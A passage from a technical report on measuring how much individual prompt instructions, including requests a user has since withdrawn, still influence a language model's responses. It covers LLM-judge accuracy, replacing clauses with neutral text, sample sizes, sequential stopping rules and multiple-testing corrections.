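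*SEQUOR* tested four judges on answers that other models had written either to satisfy or to violate a given clause. The judges recognised 98.1% to 98.8% of the violations but only 84.9% to 91.1% of the answers meant to comply. Some of those answers may not have complied, because the researchers checked only a subset by hand. If the error rates are taken at face value, a judge would miss 9% to 15% of relapses and report one in 0.7% to 1.7% of responses that had none. If only 1% of responses relapse, between a third and just over half of the judge's warnings would be correct.

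Judges are better suited to comparing two sets of responses. If a judge correctly accepts a share s of the responses that satisfy a clause and wrongly accepts a share f of those that violate it, the measured difference in pass rates is (s − f) times the true difference. For *SEQUOR*'s judges, s − f is between 0.83 and 0.90, so they would underestimate a clause's incremental effect by 10% to 17%. This only holds if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

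Failures that arise naturally are harder to judge than deliberate ones. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 clauses across 141 responses as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated. Judges saw each response with its full list of clauses and chose the right label 77% to 86% of the time, but always answering "satisfied" would have been right 85% of the time. The judges' macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the three labels equal weight, was only 0.44 to 0.64. They often labelled partly satisfied clauses as satisfied. If a user had withdrawn a request for bullet points, the same error could lead a judge to label a response with one leftover bullet as still fully following that request.

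The labels also varied between runs. When Lee and colleagues repeated each judgment five times with random sampling, the share of clauses whose label changed at least once ranged from 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 35% for Llama 3.2 3B. Letting Haiku reason first improved its macro-F1 slightly but raised its share of unstable labels to 14%.

Studies disagree on whether judges do better with one clause at a time. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied and on violated criteria. GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% with a separate call for each criterion and 70.4% with the whole checklist in one call. However, the benchmark's design favoured separate calls. It included only criteria on which four models had disagreed when reading whole checklists, and more than half of the reference labels came from models reading one criterion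 at a time.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two methods using newer models and human labels. Across three judges and nine sets of responses, accuracy differed significantly in only four of 27 comparisons, two favoring each method. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because a judge has to write out a verdict on every criterion with either method. With current models, separate calls are affordable but may not be more accurate. Their practical advantage for withdrawn clauses is that the judge needs to see only the response and the clause, so the user's cancellation can't affect the verdict.

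Adding a second judge is a weak safeguard because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a cheaper kind of model that gives a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Labelling a small sample by hand would be a better test of a judge. Jev may still be useful for measurements that need many verdicts, since it made about 5,000 for six cents, while the cheapest language-model judge cost $1.84.

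The choice of judge can also change the result considerably. In one test by Pan and colleagues, three judges scored the same responses. When they read whole checklists without reasoning, their figures for the share of criteria satisfied ranged from 55% to 80%. Judging the criteria in separate calls with reasoning narrowed the range to between 62% and 74%. Persistence figures from different judges are therefore not comparable. Judges' accuracy also depends on the type of clause. Four judges were right on 79% to 87% of criteria about tone, but on 67% to 86% of those about format, which a program can often check exactly.

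Even a perfect judge might not be able to tell whether the instruction caused the friendly tone in the example. Many assistants write that way unasked, so the chance-satisfaction rate is probably high.

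## Measuring one instruction's influence by taking it out

A developer who wants to know whether a request for a friendly tone has any effect can take it out, generate new responses and count how many are still friendly. Zhu's probe does this for each clause, with neutral text in the clause's place and the clause's checker to do the counting. Adherence is the probability that a response to the full prompt passes:

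A = Pr(pass | full prompt)

The incremental effect is how far this probability falls without the clause:

B = A − Pr(pass | prompt with the clause neutralised)

If 19 of 20 updates are friendly with the request and 18 of 20 are friendly without it, the estimates are A = 0.95 and B = 0.05. The updates are nearly always friendly, as requested, but the request makes almost no difference.

A low A can be just as misleading, because an instruction the model often breaks can still have a large influence. Suppose 11 of 20 updates keep to a limit of 100 words, but only 2 of 20 would be that short without it. A is then 0.55 and B is 0.45. A developer who looked only at A might delete the limit as useless, and far fewer updates would stay within 100 words.

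### Five states

Zhu combines the two measurements into five states. A is high when it is above 0.8, and ReBIND treats B as zero when it is between −0.2 and 0.2. The table gives a made-up example of each state, with 20 responses to each prompt.

| State | Clause | Passes with it | Passes without it | A | B | ReBIND's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Define `audit_log` | 19 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Deliver the response |
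| Redundant | Use only the standard library | 20 | 19 | 1.00 | 0.05 | Deliver, and perhaps spend fewer samples on this clause |
| Underpowered | At most 100 words | 11 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Add a short example, or fix the opening of the response |
| Inert | End with "Questions to Dana" | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Repeat the clause in a final checklist, or reword it as a command |
| Adverse | Do not use the word "very" | 12 | 19 | 0.60 | −0.35 | Undo the last rewording and flag the clause |

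If the samples leave the state too uncertain, ReBIND marks the diagnosis as not confident.

The model often breaks both the word limit and the closing phrase instruction, but B suggests different problems. The model responds to the word limit, but not reliably, so a stronger version may be enough. The closing phrase instruction has no visible effect in its current position, so ReBIND tries moving or rewording it. The ban on "very" does harm because the model rarely used the word until the ban mentioned it.

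The pass rate without the clause must lie between 0 and 1, so B can't be greater than A or less than A − 1. With these cut-offs, an adverse clause must therefore have adherence below 0.8, although Zhu's scheme allows any level. A clause with adherence below 0.2 can't count as underpowered, even if it causes all of its passes.

The cut-offs can also hide important effects. If a clause raises the pass rate from 0.80 to 0.95, B is 0.15 and ReBIND labels the clause redundant, even though it prevents three-quarters of the failures. When a failure would be serious, the developer should check both pass rates as well as the label.

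### What to put in the clause's place

Deleting a clause is the simplest way to take it out, and it shows directly what would happen if the developer dropped the clause from the prompt. But deletion also shortens the prompt and shifts everything after the clause. It can leave a gap in a numbered list, or a later "same as above" that no longer refers to anything. Any of these changes could affect the pass rate, so Zhu instead replaces the clause with a neutral placeholder of equal length.

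Zhu compared the two methods on ten clauses. The methods agreed on six, which is no better than chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.000). Zhu concludes that deletion cannot serve as a shortcut for the other method.

Ten clauses, however, are too few to show much. With six agreements out of ten, the true agreement rate could lie anywhere between about 31% and 83%. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one method gives every clause the same label, and with ten clauses, two possible labels and six agreements, it can't be exactly zero any other way. The result may therefore reflect a sample with too little variety. Two runs of the same method would also disagree on some clauses, because responses vary at random. The comparison is a good reason to choose one method and stick to it, but it doesn't show how much the two methods differ.

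*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) provides better evidence that the choice between deleting and replacing text can matter, though for words rather than clauses. It tested methods that mark which words in an input supposedly determined a model's answer. The tests kept the 20% of tokens marked as most important and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. If the marking is right, the kept tokens should preserve the answer better than a random 20% would.

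In 5 of 28 combinations of model and task, replacing tokens instead of deleting them changed the conclusion about whether the marked tokens did better than random ones. The most extreme case was a Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another. The marked tokens beat random ones 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the two figures were almost identical.

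These tests removed four-fifths of an input, so taking one clause out of a long prompt should disturb a model much less. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the difference between them as a measure of uncertainty. Doing this for every clause would double the computation, but it is reasonable for the few clauses on which a decision depends.

Neutral text must not name the behaviour or ask for anything that affects the checker's result. For example, if the clause is a word limit, the neutral text can't ask for brevity. An administrative remark is a sensible choice. As a control in one experiment, Zhu added a remark about document-numbering rules to the scripts, and 14.0% of solutions relapsed, compared with 13.5% without it. The remark had no detectable effect, although the data can't rule out one of about four percentage points in either direction. Zhu also ran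 the probe on clauses with no bearing on the code, to see how far B differs from zero by chance.

Whether two texts are equally long also depends on the unit of length. Li and colleagues matched the length of their replacement text by counting words separated by spaces, and found that token counts could still differ substantially.

The replacement should cover only the instruction's clause. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that removing the question from a prompt disrupts the response regardless of the other evidence in it, so the question gets overwhelming credit. A formatting rule would also get too much credit if the developer neutralised the whole message and that message included the task.

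Replacing an instruction with neutral text measures its influence better than replacing it with an opposite instruction. Suppose 19 of 20 updates are friendly when the prompt requests a friendly tone, 18 when neutral text replaces that request, and 2 when an instruction to be curt replaces it. The drop from 19 to 2 shows that instructions can change the tone, but the friendly request adds almost nothing, since 18 updates are friendly without it.

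An opposite instruction that names the behaviour can encourage it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with a natural one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model's most likely response still contained the word, and in 13% of the cases where it didn't. Some of that gap follows from how Rana sorted the cases, since a word is more likely to appear if its probability has gone up. But even the lower figure is high enough that a ban is not a neutral baseline.

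### A withdrawn clause has two texts

When a user withdraws a clause, the prompt usually contains both the original request and the message cancelling it. A developer can neutralise either one or both, and each choice measures something different. Suppose a user asked for an empty function called `sanitize_args` and later cancelled the request. In the invented counts below, a "pass" means the solution defines the function.

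| Prompt | Passes out of 20 | Full prompt's rate minus this rate | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 8 | | How often does the model relapse? |
| Original request neutralised | 2 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | How much does the old request still add, given the cancellation? |
| Cancellation neutralised | 19 | 0.40 − 0.95 = −0.55 | How much does the cancellation change the behaviour? |
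| Both neutralised | 0 | 0.40 − 0 = 0.40 | How much more common is the behaviour than if the prompt contained neither text? |

The 0.30 is the incremental effect of the withdrawn request, or how much relapse would disappear if that request were no longer in the prompt. The 0.40 is closer to Wu and colleagues' standard, a conversation in which the user never mentioned the requirement.

The −0.55 shows that the cancellation has an effect, but the eight relapses in 20 show that it doesn't work well enough. A developer who looked only at this comparison might miss those relapses. If the cancelling message also forbids the function, as in Zhu's scripts, the ban is a clause in force with its own checker, which passes when the function is absent. By that checker, the ban has A = 0.60 and B = 0.55 and counts as underpowered, so strengthening it makes sense.

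Strengthening the original request would make no sense, even though its values, A = 0.40 and B = 0.30, put it in the same state. ReBIND's five actions suit clauses in force. For a tombstone, the developer wants a low A and a B near zero, which would be a fault in a clause still in force. The developer therefore has to check a clause's status in the ledger before acting on its diagnosis.

Two of 20 solutions still define the function when only the original request is neutralised, and none of 20 do when the cancelling message is neutralised too. The prompts differ only in that message, so it may cause a few relapses itself by naming the function. A difference this small could easily be chance, but a list naming the withdrawn rules had this effect on Llama-3.1-8B in Varshney and Yadav's tests. Training may change this effect, because after they trained the model to write such a list itself,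 leaving out the withdrawn rules did not make it relapse less often.

The size of a cancellation's effect may also depend on what comes after it. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that an instruction not to mention something could make models more likely to mention it. This tendency appeared immediately after the instruction and grew when the text that followed was longer or related in meaning. Zhu did not see relapse increase when unrelated messages followed the cancellation. A developer should therefore measure the cancellation's effect in the actual conversation, not in a shortened copy.

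How the relapse rate of 0.40 divides between the two texts depends on the order in which the developer neutralises them. If the developer neutralises the original request first and then the cancellation, the rate falls by 0.30 and then by 0.10. In the opposite order, it rises by 0.55 and then falls by 0.95. Both divisions are correct, and Shapley values, a method for measuring several clauses together, average over such orders.

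These comparisons are harder to interpret with real messages. Neutralising Zhu's whole cancelling message would also remove its request for lean code, which still applies and discourages extra functions of any kind. Removing only the original request leaves a cancellation of something the user never asked for, and some of the 0.30 could come from the model's reaction to that oddity.

### Earlier replies as a third carrier

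The model's earlier replies can also lead it to repeat a behaviour the user has withdrawn. Suppose it defined `sanitize_args` in three solutions before the user cancelled the request for it. Neutralising both the request and the cancellation leaves those three examples in the prompt. If 6 of 20 new solutions still define the function, and none do once the examples are also removed, the earlier replies account for the rate of 0.30.

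Replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and generating only the final response again, as Li and colleagues did, removes this influence with the least compute. However, it also removes anything useful in the replies, and in their tasks with a right or wrong answer it turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. For code, you can instead cut only the unwanted function out of the earlier solutions. This keeps the rest of the code in the prompt, but the edited replies are not exactly what the model wrote.

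Neither edit reproduces the conversation that would have taken place without the request. Later replies may have copied from earlier ones, so changing one reply can leave its influence in the replies after it. Li and colleagues dealt with this by replacing one reply, keeping everything before it and regenerating all later replies from the user's recorded messages. To remove a request completely, the developer has to neutralise it and regenerate every reply from that turn onwards. If the user made the request at turn 2 and the next response is due at turn 8, each sample requires seven replies instead of one, and 20 samples require 140.

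Some of the recorded messages may then no longer make sense. If the user had written "move that function to the top", the new conversation might contain no such function. The result therefore shows only how the response changes when the user's later messages stay the same, even though the user might have written something else after different replies.

Regenerating replies can also change the outcome by itself. Li and colleagues took 60 edits that had shown large effects and ran each two more times, with the sampling temperature set to zero to reduce randomness. For 17 of the edits, the result (helped, harmed or made no difference) differed across the three runs. The developer therefore needs to regenerate the same replies for the baseline, with the original request still in the prompt. If the developer instead compares the new conversations with the original recording, B will mix the effect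 of the request with ordinary variation between runs.

### Effects that B misses

B measures a clause's effect only on the result of that clause's own checker. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes a function to find the largest element of a list. With the plain request, two of five solutions used an explicit loop. When the prompt also asked for three helper variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`, all five did. A checker for the variable names would miss this change. The samples are small, and a shift at least that large towards loops would happen by chance about one time in twelve. Still, a request about names could plausibly affect the structure of the code.

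The developer can partly remedy this by running every checker in the ledger on the responses already collected with and without the clause. This would show, for example, whether a word limit makes the model drop the closing phrase. But with many checkers, some differences will appear by chance, and changes that no checker tests for will still go undetected.

B also misses influence that a clause shares with a duplicate. In the earlier example, the user asks both for bullet points and for a template that uses them. Suppose all 20 updates have bullets. Nineteen still do when either clause is neutralised alone, but only one does when both are. Each clause has a B of 0.05, so ReBIND would classify both as redundant, yet together they account for 0.95. A developer who dropped both because neither seemed necessary would lose the bullets in nearly every update.

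*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents. If every agent has an identical clone, removing any one agent changes nothing because its clone does the same work.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of test can miss when long documents repeat a fact. The researchers asked four models questions whose answers appeared in more than one place, then masked either one location or all of them. When they masked only the location that a benchmark listed as the source, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they masked every copy they had found. So for 41% to 56% of the correct answers, masking one location wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact. These figures cover only 25 to 32 correct answers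 per model, and the researchers chose inputs because they contained copies, so the results don't show how common the problem is or how often instructions hide each other's influence.

Removing one copy of a clause shows whether the response depends on that copy, and removing all of them shows whether it depends on the content at all. As Yuan and colleagues point out, neither test reveals which copy the model used. A value of B near zero therefore correctly indicates that a clause adds little beyond the rest of the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model is ignoring the clause. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* makes measuring this added contribution the goal of its method, which credits a passage only with what the remaining text does not already supply.

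The developer has to find duplicates before measuring their joint effect. Two clauses with the same checker are easy to match, but the template in the example contains no sentence asking for bullets, so it is harder to match. Searching for shared words returns too many false matches, while a stricter search misses many duplicates. Yuan and colleagues had a model confirm each suspected copy, and by their corrected count this method found 55% of the pages that contained a copy.

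If the pass rate without the clause is close to the chance-satisfaction rate, the model tends to behave that way anyway. If it is much higher, something else in the prompt is probably causing the same behaviour. In the example, 19 of 20 updates still had bullets without the direct request, although the model would rarely use them unasked.

The warning matters most for withdrawn clauses. Suppose 8 of 20 solutions define a cancelled function, and 8 of 20 still do after the developer neutralises the original request. B is zero, but the old request may still have influence. The model almost never writes such a function unasked, so the developer should look for another source, such as an earlier reply, a stored preference or a line in a project's instruction file.

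## How many samples a reliable estimate takes

The examples so far used 20 responses to each prompt. Whether 20 is enough depends on how often responses pass the checker, how small an effect the developer needs to detect, and how often the developer can accept a wrong conclusion.

### Why one pair of responses proves nothing

The smallest test compares one response to the full prompt with one response to the prompt without the clause. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that any difference between the two could be chance, since each response is a single draw from many possible outputs. If a clause has no effect and responses pass its checker with probability p under either prompt, the two pass/fail results still differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 11% when p is 0.94.

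A single pair also misses real effects. Suppose 40% of solutions define the cancelled `sanitize_args` when the old request is in the prompt, and 10% do when it isn't. One pair will show no difference 58% of the time, and 6% of the time only the solution written without the request will define it.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token, does not solve this. At temperature zero, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes such variation to hardware effects, such as parallel computation on graphics processors, and notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature. Even repeatable output could mislead if the application normally samples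 at a higher temperature, because the single most likely solution may lack `sanitize_args` although 40% of the solutions users receive contain it.

### The noise in a difference of two pass rates

A single response that passes with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent responses divides the variance by n. B is the difference between two such averages, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so with p₁ for the pass rate with the clause and p₀ for the rate without it, the standard deviation of the estimate is

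√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / n )

With ten responses to each prompt and both pass rates at 0.94, the standard deviation of B is √(2 × 0.94 × 0.06 / 10) = 0.106. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard deviations of the truth, so B can come out around 0.2 or −0.2 even when the clause has no effect. The next table gives the value of two standard deviations for other cases in which the clause has no effect.

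| Responses per prompt | Pass rate 0.94 | Pass rate 0.8 | Pass rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many responses. To bring two standard deviations down to 0.2, a developer needs 12 responses per prompt at a pass rate of 0.94 and 50 at a pass rate of 0.5. Measuring B to within 0.05 at a pass rate of 0.5 would take 800 responses per prompt.

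Using the same random numbers for both prompts can reduce noise, because random variation that affects both responses cancels out in the difference. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) showed that sharing randomness can reduce the number of samples needed to compare two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing because comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the variation between questions. A probe of one conversation has no variation between questions, so it can benefit only from shared randomness. Zhu fixes the random seeds, but the model's provider honours them only some of the time, so it is safer to plan with the formula for independent responses.

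The formula also assumes that each response is sampled independently. If a provider returns a cached reply ten times, the developer has only one sample. Zhu's logs contain no cached replies.

### ReBIND's probe, round by round

ReBIND doesn't fix the number of responses in advance. It samples until the answer is clear enough:

1. Draw one response to the full prompt and one to the prompt with the clause neutralised, and run the clause's checker on both.
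2. Update a probability distribution for each of the two pass rates.
3. From the first distribution, calculate how probable it is that A is above 0.8. From both together, calculate how probable it is that B is below −0.2, between −0.2 and 0.2, or above 0.2.
4. Stop if at least three rounds are complete and the probe has reached 80% confidence in one answer about A and one about B.
5. After 30 rounds, stop in any case. If either answer is still below 80%, record the diagnosis as not confident.

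The "not confident" result keeps a weak guess from being mistaken for a finding. Other parts of ReBIND don't silently use such a diagnosis, so the system won't reword a clause because of an unlucky run.

The second step uses Beta distributions, which describe an unknown probability. The calculation starts from a prior, meaning what one assumes before seeing any data. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the updated distribution after s passes and f failures, called the posterior, is Beta(a + s, b + f). Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the same model in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* to estimate how often a prompt produces a given behaviour.

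The simplest prior is uniform, Beta(1, 1), which treats every pass rate as equally likely. After k passes and no failures, the posterior density at a pass rate p is (k + 1)pᵏ. The area under it up to 0.8 is 0.8^(k+1), and therefore

Pr(A > 0.8) = 1 − 0.8^(k+1)

Six passes in a row give 0.79 and seven give 0.83, so the probe rates adherence as high only after seven. One failure raises the requirement to 13 rounds, two failures to 20 and three to 26. A clause with a true adherence of 0.9 fails twice in 20 rounds on average, so confirming even a well-followed clause can take 20 rounds.

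Low adherence is much easier to establish. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the pass rate is below 0.8 is already 80%, and two passes in three rounds raise it to 82%. The probe usually continues past this point because of the test of B. Even if all three responses without the clause fail, the probability that B exceeds 0.2 is only 78%.

Zhu does not state which prior ReBIND uses, and the choice matters with so few samples. A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. Under that prior, four passes in a row give a probability of 0.83 that A is above 0.8. A probe rebuilt from the published description could therefore stop after four passes or need seven, with different error rates.

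### How often the diagnosis is right

Zhu tested the rule by replacing the language model with simulated coin flips whose pass rates were known. The simulation used the same code that later sampled real models, so both applied the same rule. Across a grid of true values for A and B, the probe identified the correct state at least 71.2% of the time and left at most 34% of cases undecided. It used 14.1 samples per prompt on average.

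The 71.2% accuracy may cover only the runs that reached a confident diagnosis, in which case the share of all runs that ended in a correct diagnosis is lower. It can't count undecided runs as errors, because accuracy would then be at most 66% wherever 34% of runs were undecided. An accuracy near 70% is about what the settings would suggest, because the state depends on both A and B, and two independent answers that are each right 80% of the time are both right only 64% of the time. Accuracy also depends on how close the simulated values came to the cut-offs, because no practical number of samples can reliably separate an adherence of 0.79 from one of 0.81.

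In use, the probe averaged 21.2 samples per diagnosis. Zhu interprets this as slower progress than the simulation predicted, but the figure may combine the samples for both prompts. The human labelling study covered all 762 sampled responses from 36 diagnoses, which is also 21.2 per diagnosis. If the 762 include responses to both, each prompt received only about 10.6 samples per diagnosis, and the probe was faster than in the simulation.

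For a single clause, 71% in the worst case is good enough for choosing which wording to try next, because the probe can test the clause again, but it is weak support for deleting an instruction or assuring a user that a cancelled request no longer has an effect.

### The price of looking after every round

Checking the results after each round creates more chances for a wrong conclusion. Suppose a clause has a true adherence of 0.75 and the probe tests only A, with a uniform prior. With a single check after 30 rounds, the probe wrongly classifies adherence as high 3.7% of the time. If it checks after every round and stops as soon as adherence seems high, the error rate rises to 23%. The full probe can also stop when it finds low adherence, so its error rate will differ.

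The same happens with conventional significance tests. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which the tested attribute had no effect. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% produced a false positive in about 35% of them when the simulated researcher monitored the results continuously.

Bayesian methods don't remove the problem, though opinions differ on how much it matters. A posterior correctly summarizes the data and the prior however often anyone looks at it, but a decision made when it crosses a threshold can be wrong more often with more looks. Ryan, Brock and colleagues (2020), in *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*, simulated a medical trial of a treatment that did nothing. With one early look, a final look and a success threshold of 90% posterior probability, the treatment was declared a success 19% of the time. A 95% threshold cut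 this to 9.8%. They describe simulation as the usual way to tune such thresholds, and Zhu also used it to choose the probe's settings. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) adds that some Bayesian tests, but far from all, keep their error rate when researchers stop at will.

Other methods use stopping rules that account for repeated looks at the data. In the classic one, from *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), the tester picks two pass rates to tell apart, say 0.9 and 0.8, and keeps a running score. Each pass adds ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.118, and each failure subtracts ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693, so one failure cancels about six passes. Sampling stops when the score reaches an upper or lower limit, which the tester calculates beforehand from the error rates they will accept.

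*AgentAssay* (2026) works through this example with a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the higher rate and a 10% risk of wrongly accepting it. A fixed-size test needs about 109 trials. Wald's test needs about 52 on average if the true rate is 0.9. If the true rate is 0.8, *AgentAssay* gives an average of 34, but Wald's standard approximation gives about 54, so it is safer to expect the test to halve the number of trials. ReBIND needs far fewer samples mainly because it allows much higher error rates.

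Wald's test requires the tester to follow the stopping rule chosen at the start, but newer methods allow stopping at any time, for any reason. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed such significance tests for online experiments, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes intervals that hold at every sample size at once. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, applied the idea to systems of several AI agents and kept false positives at or below 4.71% in their tests.

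This freedom can require many more samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) derives a rule of this kind for identifying a model's most frequent answer. With a 5% error rate, the rule requires at least 53 samples, even if all of them agree. ReBIND uses seven passes to answer an easier question to a much lower standard. Under a uniform prior, raising its required confidence from 80% to 95% would increase the number of passes from seven to 13.

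### Why early stopping distorts the estimate

Stopping early also biases the measured effect, even when the conclusion is right. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* explains that stopping rules tend to end a medical trial at a "random high", when chance makes the treatment look better than it is.

For example, suppose a simplified probe tests a clause whose true adherence is 0.9. The probe stops after seven rounds if all seven responses pass and otherwise continues to 30. It stops early 48% of the time and then reports an adherence of 1.00. The longer runs average 0.88 because each includes at least one failure in the first seven rounds. The average over all runs is 0.94, which is 0.04 too high.

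*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei et al., 2022) describes the same pattern in clinical trials. Trials that stop early for success overestimate the effect, and trials that run to the end underestimate it by a smaller amount. The overestimate is largest when a trial stops with little data, as ReBIND's probe often does.

In Zhu's simulations, the bias in B was at most 0.16 in either direction, which is large compared with the 0.2 that separates no effect from a real one. At worst, B would average 0.26 for a clause with a true effect of 0.1. A developer can use the probe's stopping point to choose a state, but should not report the value of B at that point as the size of the effect.

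Statisticians have formulas that correct the bias, but trials seldom use them. Of 46 trials that stopped early in one review cited by Robertson and colleagues, only three disclosed a correction. For a language model, an easier solution is to draw a new batch of fixed size after the probe stops and estimate B from that batch alone. Robertson and colleagues advise against discarding early data in clinical trials because it wastes information and may be unethical towards the patients who provided it. Discarding model responses wastes only the computation used to generate them.

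### Clauses that should have no effect

A probe may also detect effects caused by the procedure itself, for example by the position of the replaced text. To check this, Zhu ran the probe on 60 placebo clauses, administrative sentences with no bearing on the code. The checkers tested for behaviours the clauses didn't mention, so the true B should have been zero. Rauba and colleagues use similar controls for medical questions, such as changing a patient's name, which shouldn't alter the recommendation.

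Zhu drew ten responses per prompt with early stopping turned off. Some of the placebo clauses had checkers that responses almost never pass. B was always zero for these clauses, which shows only that they did not introduce the behaviour. The other clauses had checkers that responses usually pass. Their average B was 0.007, and the largest was 0.300 in absolute value. The 95th percentile was 0.200, the edge of the band that ReBIND treats as zero.

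That match is not very striking, because with ten responses per prompt B can only move in steps of 0.1, so the percentile could take only a few values. The more informative comparison is with the 0.208 that chance alone predicts at a pass rate of about 0.94. The placebo results vary no more than that, so replacing a sentence with neutral text of equal length doesn't seem to have an effect of its own.

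The result also shows that the band has no safety margin. At a pass rate of 0.94 and ten responses per prompt, chance produces a B of at least 0.2 in absolute value for about 14% of irrelevant clauses, and at least 0.3 for about 2%. At a pass rate of 0.5, 26% would reach 0.3. The test provides little evidence about clauses with a pass rate that low. It also didn't cover early stopping, which Zhu had turned off, or other positions in the prompt, since every placebo clause was in the same place.

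For withdrawn clauses, the band is too wide. Even if the old request caused every relapse in the experiment where Zhu measured a rate of 13.5%, B would be 0.135 and ReBIND would treat it as zero. Thirty rounds without a relapse rule out only relapse rates above about 10% with 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 responses without a relapse. A developer who cares about occasional relapses needs a narrower band for tombstones and many more samples than the probe's limit allows.

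### Testing many clauses

A long conversation may contain dozens of clauses, and each test is another chance of a false finding. If m independent tests each have a false-positive rate of α, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%. With the placebo test's settings, each irrelevant clause has about a 2% chance of falling outside the band, but the chance that at least one of 20 does is about 36%.

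The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests would have to meet a threshold of 0.25%. Rauba and colleagues note that a stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect and that extra samples can compensate. By their formula, detecting a given effect 80% of the time takes about 1.9 times as many samples per clause for 20 clauses as for one.

Zhu uses a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, across families of clauses. It limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, instead of the chance of making even one. The developer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank divided by m, multiplied by the share of false findings the developer will accept. That result and all those before it count as findings. This suits a developer looking for clauses to reword, since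 one unnecessary rewording does little harm. If a single false finding would block a response, Bonferroni is the better choice.

Neither correction makes the individual diagnoses more accurate. Suppose a conversation has ten clauses, all as hard to classify as the worst case in the simulation. If the probe returned a diagnosis for all ten, about three would be wrong. If it left some undecided, fewer of the ten would be diagnosed correctly.

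Extra samples help most where the answer is still uncertain. Kher and colleagues chose each new sample by how much they expected it to reduce uncertainty about which prompts exceed a threshold. On two benchmarks for AI agents, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer responses than spreading them evenly across prompts. It offered little advantage on a set of harmful requests, nearly all of which the model treated alike. The method should save samples, as it did on the agent benchmarks, when a conversation has a few doubtful clauses among many obvious ones.

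## Measuring many instructions at once, or without a checker

A long conversation can leave 20 clauses in force. With 20 responses per prompt, probing them one by one takes 800 responses, including a new set of responses to the full prompt for each clause. Sharing one full-prompt set across all the clauses cuts the total to 420, but an unlucky set then pushes all the estimates in the same direction.

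Going much lower means removing several clauses at once.

### Removing clauses in random combinations

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set out this approach for documents. They wanted to know which sentences of a supplied text had led a model to write a particular statement. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make copies of the prompt in which a coin toss decides whether each source stays.
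3. For each copy, compute the probability p that the model would produce the original response word for word.
4. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sources present. Each source's weight is its score.

In ContextCite's example, a Llama model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 copies are enough. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero, because ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 observations. LASSO works here because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

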